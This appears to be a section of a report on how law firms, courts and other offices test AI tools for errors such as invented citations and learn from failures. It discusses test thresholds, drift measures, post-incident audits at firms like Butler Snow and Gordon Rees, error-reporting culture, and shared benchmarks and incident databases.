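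Chishti and colleagues propose that users group their test questions by risk and set a minimum score for each group. If an updated tool scores below any minimum, the organisation reviews the update before adopting it. A law firm could have separate groups for invented cases, misquotations and missing precedents, so that better style could not make up for lower accuracy. The firm can refuse an update only if the vendor lets it stay on the old version.

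Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on 25 coding prompts with seven Claude models. Performance stayed stable on some kinds of task but got worse on others, such as producing data in a strict format. One model wrote code that passed all its tests one day and code that failed a test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but random variation could also explain the failure, because the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They therefore ran each prompt three to five times, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how many runs are enough.

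For a tool that sorts items into categories, *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of change:

drift = requests with a different outcome after the update ÷ all requests tested

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 old alerts through both versions and 30 get a different recommendation. The drift is 3%, and a senior investigator can examine those 30, starting with any that moved from "escalate" to "dismiss". Some changes will be improvements, and the measure misses changes in the text when the category stays the same, so it can't replace a check of accuracy. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of examples and a fresh one. The permanent set shows whether known errors have returned, and the fresh set can reveal new ones.

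An office may need to retest even if the tool stays the same. Williams points out that the tool starts to give outdated answers when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. The office then also needs to update its answer key.

### Did reforms after public failures reduce errors?

The law firm Butler Snow produced the most thorough public audit after one of its lawyers put citations that ChatGPT had invented into two court papers in a case about Alabama's prisons. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that its lawyers had checked every citation in 40 case files, going back to April 2023. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither team found another invented case.

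The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) gave the firm credit for the independent investigation. It reprimanded three lawyers but cited the investigation as its reason for not suspending them, and it released the firm without sanction.

The audit is good evidence that these lawyers had not routinely cited invented cases. It doesn't show how common errors are across the firm, because it covered only filings that the lawyers on that case and one colleague made in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. It also can't show whether the firm's new procedures work, because it examined filings made before those procedures were introduced.

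The case of Gordon Rees, one of America's 100 largest law firms by revenue, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a reform. In June 2023 the firm adopted a policy that required users to verify AI output before sending it outside the firm. In July 2025 one of its lawyers filed a motion in a hospital's bankruptcy case that contained invented quotations and citations. Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the lawyer had not followed the policy. In September the firm added a rule that somebody must check, before any brief is filed, whether each case is still good law and whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say". It also trained all its partners and planned sessions in every office.

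The firm rechecked the lawyer's other filings and found no problems except one it already knew about, in a Georgia case. It also paid its opponents' legal fees, about $55,700 in total. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*, the judge ordered the firm to give all its lawyers his opinion and the updated policies, but did not sanction it.

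Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports two later problems involving the same Gordon Rees partner. In December 2025 a magistrate judge criticised citations in one of the partner's cases because they did not support the points made. The article doesn't date the brief containing them, so the partner may have filed it before the new rule. In February 2026, opponents in another case accused the firm of inventing quotations and stating the opposite of what cases had decided.

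Nobody has established that AI caused the errors alleged in February, and the opponents stand to gain from the accusation. But the September rule covers human errors too, so if the accusation is right, either nobody did the required check or the check missed the errors.

The two federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted rulings in 2025 also changed their procedures. Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This should expose any case that does not exist, and it makes quotations easier to check. Judge Neals replaced his verbal ban on AI drafting with a written policy and a formal multi-level review system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

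These reforms strengthen review, but both judges said the faulty drafts became public before the usual review. To address that cause, a court would need to make it impossible for staff to release an unapproved ruling.

Wilbur reports that Sullivan & Cromwell promised a full review of how the errors in its bankruptcy motion arose. More training on the dangers of AI would probably not be enough to prevent similar errors. The firm's training already warned about invented citations, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

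A firm that averages one public failure a year has a 37% chance of having none in the next year by luck alone, so a year without one would not show that a reform had worked. Audits before and after the reform would be more informative. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate of faulty citations from 2% to 1%, a firm would need to check about 2,300 citations in each audit, or more if errors cluster in the same briefs. Morgan Lewis checked slightly more than that for Butler Snow, so a large firm could manage an audit of that size.

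### What surveys and interviews add

The available surveys mostly cover policies, training and value for money, not how many errors reviewers catch. Williams cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of law firm respondents reported having no AI policy and most had received no training in generative AI. In a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders, 83% could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. This suggests that many lack basic information about their tools, though some of the 83% may still measure accuracy.

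Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) draws on 17 interviews, nine of them with judges or judicial officers. It advises courts to move from informal experiments to a documented programme that defines when and how staff use AI. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts and lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in its advice to choose professional tools over general ones. A documented programme would make testing easier, but courts would still have to test the work to learn how accurate it is.

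Records of past failures contain little about what organisations learned. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined entries in public incident databases on invented legal citations from New York, Utah and California. The entries describe what the courts did, such as ordering a Utah lawyer to pay the other side's fees, refund his client and donate $1,000 to a legal charity. They report no changes by the lawyers' firms, though the firms may have made changes that no journalist wrote about.

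### Why the knowledge stays where it is

**Fear of blame** can stop people from reporting errors even to their own managers. A lawyer at the law firm Gordon Rees at first blamed clerical mistakes for invented citations and denied using AI. The firm's management learned of the citations a week after its opponents raised them in court, and only because the judge threatened sanctions.

Hospitals also have trouble getting staff to report errors that did no harm. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a study in which 76.5% of nurses did not report near misses. The nurses interviewed for the paper itself feared the consequences, doubted that reporting would help, found the system confusing or did not recognise the event as a near miss. Lawyers have similar reasons to fix an AI error without reporting it, particularly if their promotion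 depends on the person they would report it to.

**Liability** gives the firm itself a reason not to log AI errors, because a client who loses a case could use the log to argue that the firm was negligent. But a firm that keeps no records is less able to prevent the next error, and courts have been more lenient with firms that investigate. Butler Snow's audit, for example, helped its lawyers avoid suspension.

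**Confidentiality and privilege** make a log's contents risky to share, because an entry may quote a client's documents or reveal a lawyer's strategy. Williams cites a New York ruling that gives a litigant's AI prompts conditional protection as material prepared for trial. A firm might lose that protection by sending the prompts to a vendor or a public database. A bank has even less freedom, because American law forbids it to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Both could share the type of error, the kind of task and the tool without sharing the documents.

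Vendors hold much of the information needed to find the cause of an error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that many AI developers keep data only briefly or not at all, and that investigators may need access to proprietary systems to reconstruct what happened. Deleting data quickly protects clients but destroys evidence. Offices can avoid this conflict by keeping their own secure copies of prompts and outputs. According to Williams, New York's courts already keep judges' and staff's prompts as official records open to audit.

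Staff turnover makes written records more important, but they help only if people use them. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research centre, found that staff often neglected wikis and questionnaires intended to preserve lessons. Everyone interviewed mentioned a lack of time. A button in the drafting software that lets lawyers label corrections as they make them would probably work better than a separate form.

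Junior staff may lose, or never develop, the ability to recognise the tool's mistakes. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a report based on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms. The report warns that dependence on AI is weakening lawyers' judgement, especially among juniors who use it for routine work. The evidence is weak because the interviews record leaders' opinions and the report comes from a consultancy that specialises in changing behaviour. In the Minnesota trial, however, students who had used AI while studying a topic did better when they later worked without it.

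The risk still matters for testing, because somebody has to know the right answers. A firm could have juniors do a random selection of tasks without AI, which would give them practice and give the firm independent work to compare with the tool's output.

### Shared test sets and incident databases

Each office currently has to discover a tool's weaknesses for itself. Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build shared sets of legal tasks with agreed answers, and keep them up to date. They would also build software that lets an office run standard tests on its own files. A legal aid office could then publish a tool's error rate on eviction cases without revealing anything about its clients. Each result would need a label giving the task, jurisdiction, document type and tool version, so that readers know where it applies.

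Public benchmarks face serious objections, some of which Williams raises. Few resemble the matters that most lawyers handle. Lawyers often disagree about the right answer, and many benchmarks go out of date because nobody maintains them. Williams cites a proposal for a "living benchmark" rerun every quarter, but this requires a permanent organisation and money. If the questions are public, developers may also train their models on them, deliberately or not. Keeping some questions secret would help, but it would make the answers harder for outsiders to check.

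Incident databases are easier to start because they need only reports. An office can use them to decide what kinds of error to test for, but not to estimate how often a tool makes them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, says its data can't be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors because nobody knows how much people used each system. For example, if one tool has 100,000 users and 50 reported failures, and another has 1,000 users and five, the second has a tenth as many reports but ten times as many per user.

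The registry's creators also warn that a database can spread disputed accusations and help people find ways to attack a system. To reduce these risks, they include source links, confidence labels and a record of corrections. In legal cases, the tool may be unknown. Charlotin lists it as "unidentified" in a Kansas case, for example, so a firm that uses AI can't tell whether the entry concerns its own tool.

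A confidential reporting system could collect errors that people would not admit publicly. *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* recommends the approach of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which offers pilots and air traffic controllers an amnesty to encourage them to report their own mistakes. By the agency's own assessment, the programme has fixed more problems than any other in a high-risk field.

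*Duties of Candour in Healthcare* questions whether protected reporting would work as well in medicine, and whether it is fair to keep information from the patients affected. Clients could likewise object if a law firm reported an error to a confidential database but not to them. That objection is weaker for errors that a reviewer caught before anyone relied on them. Those errors are also missing from public databases of court cases, so collecting them would add the most new information.
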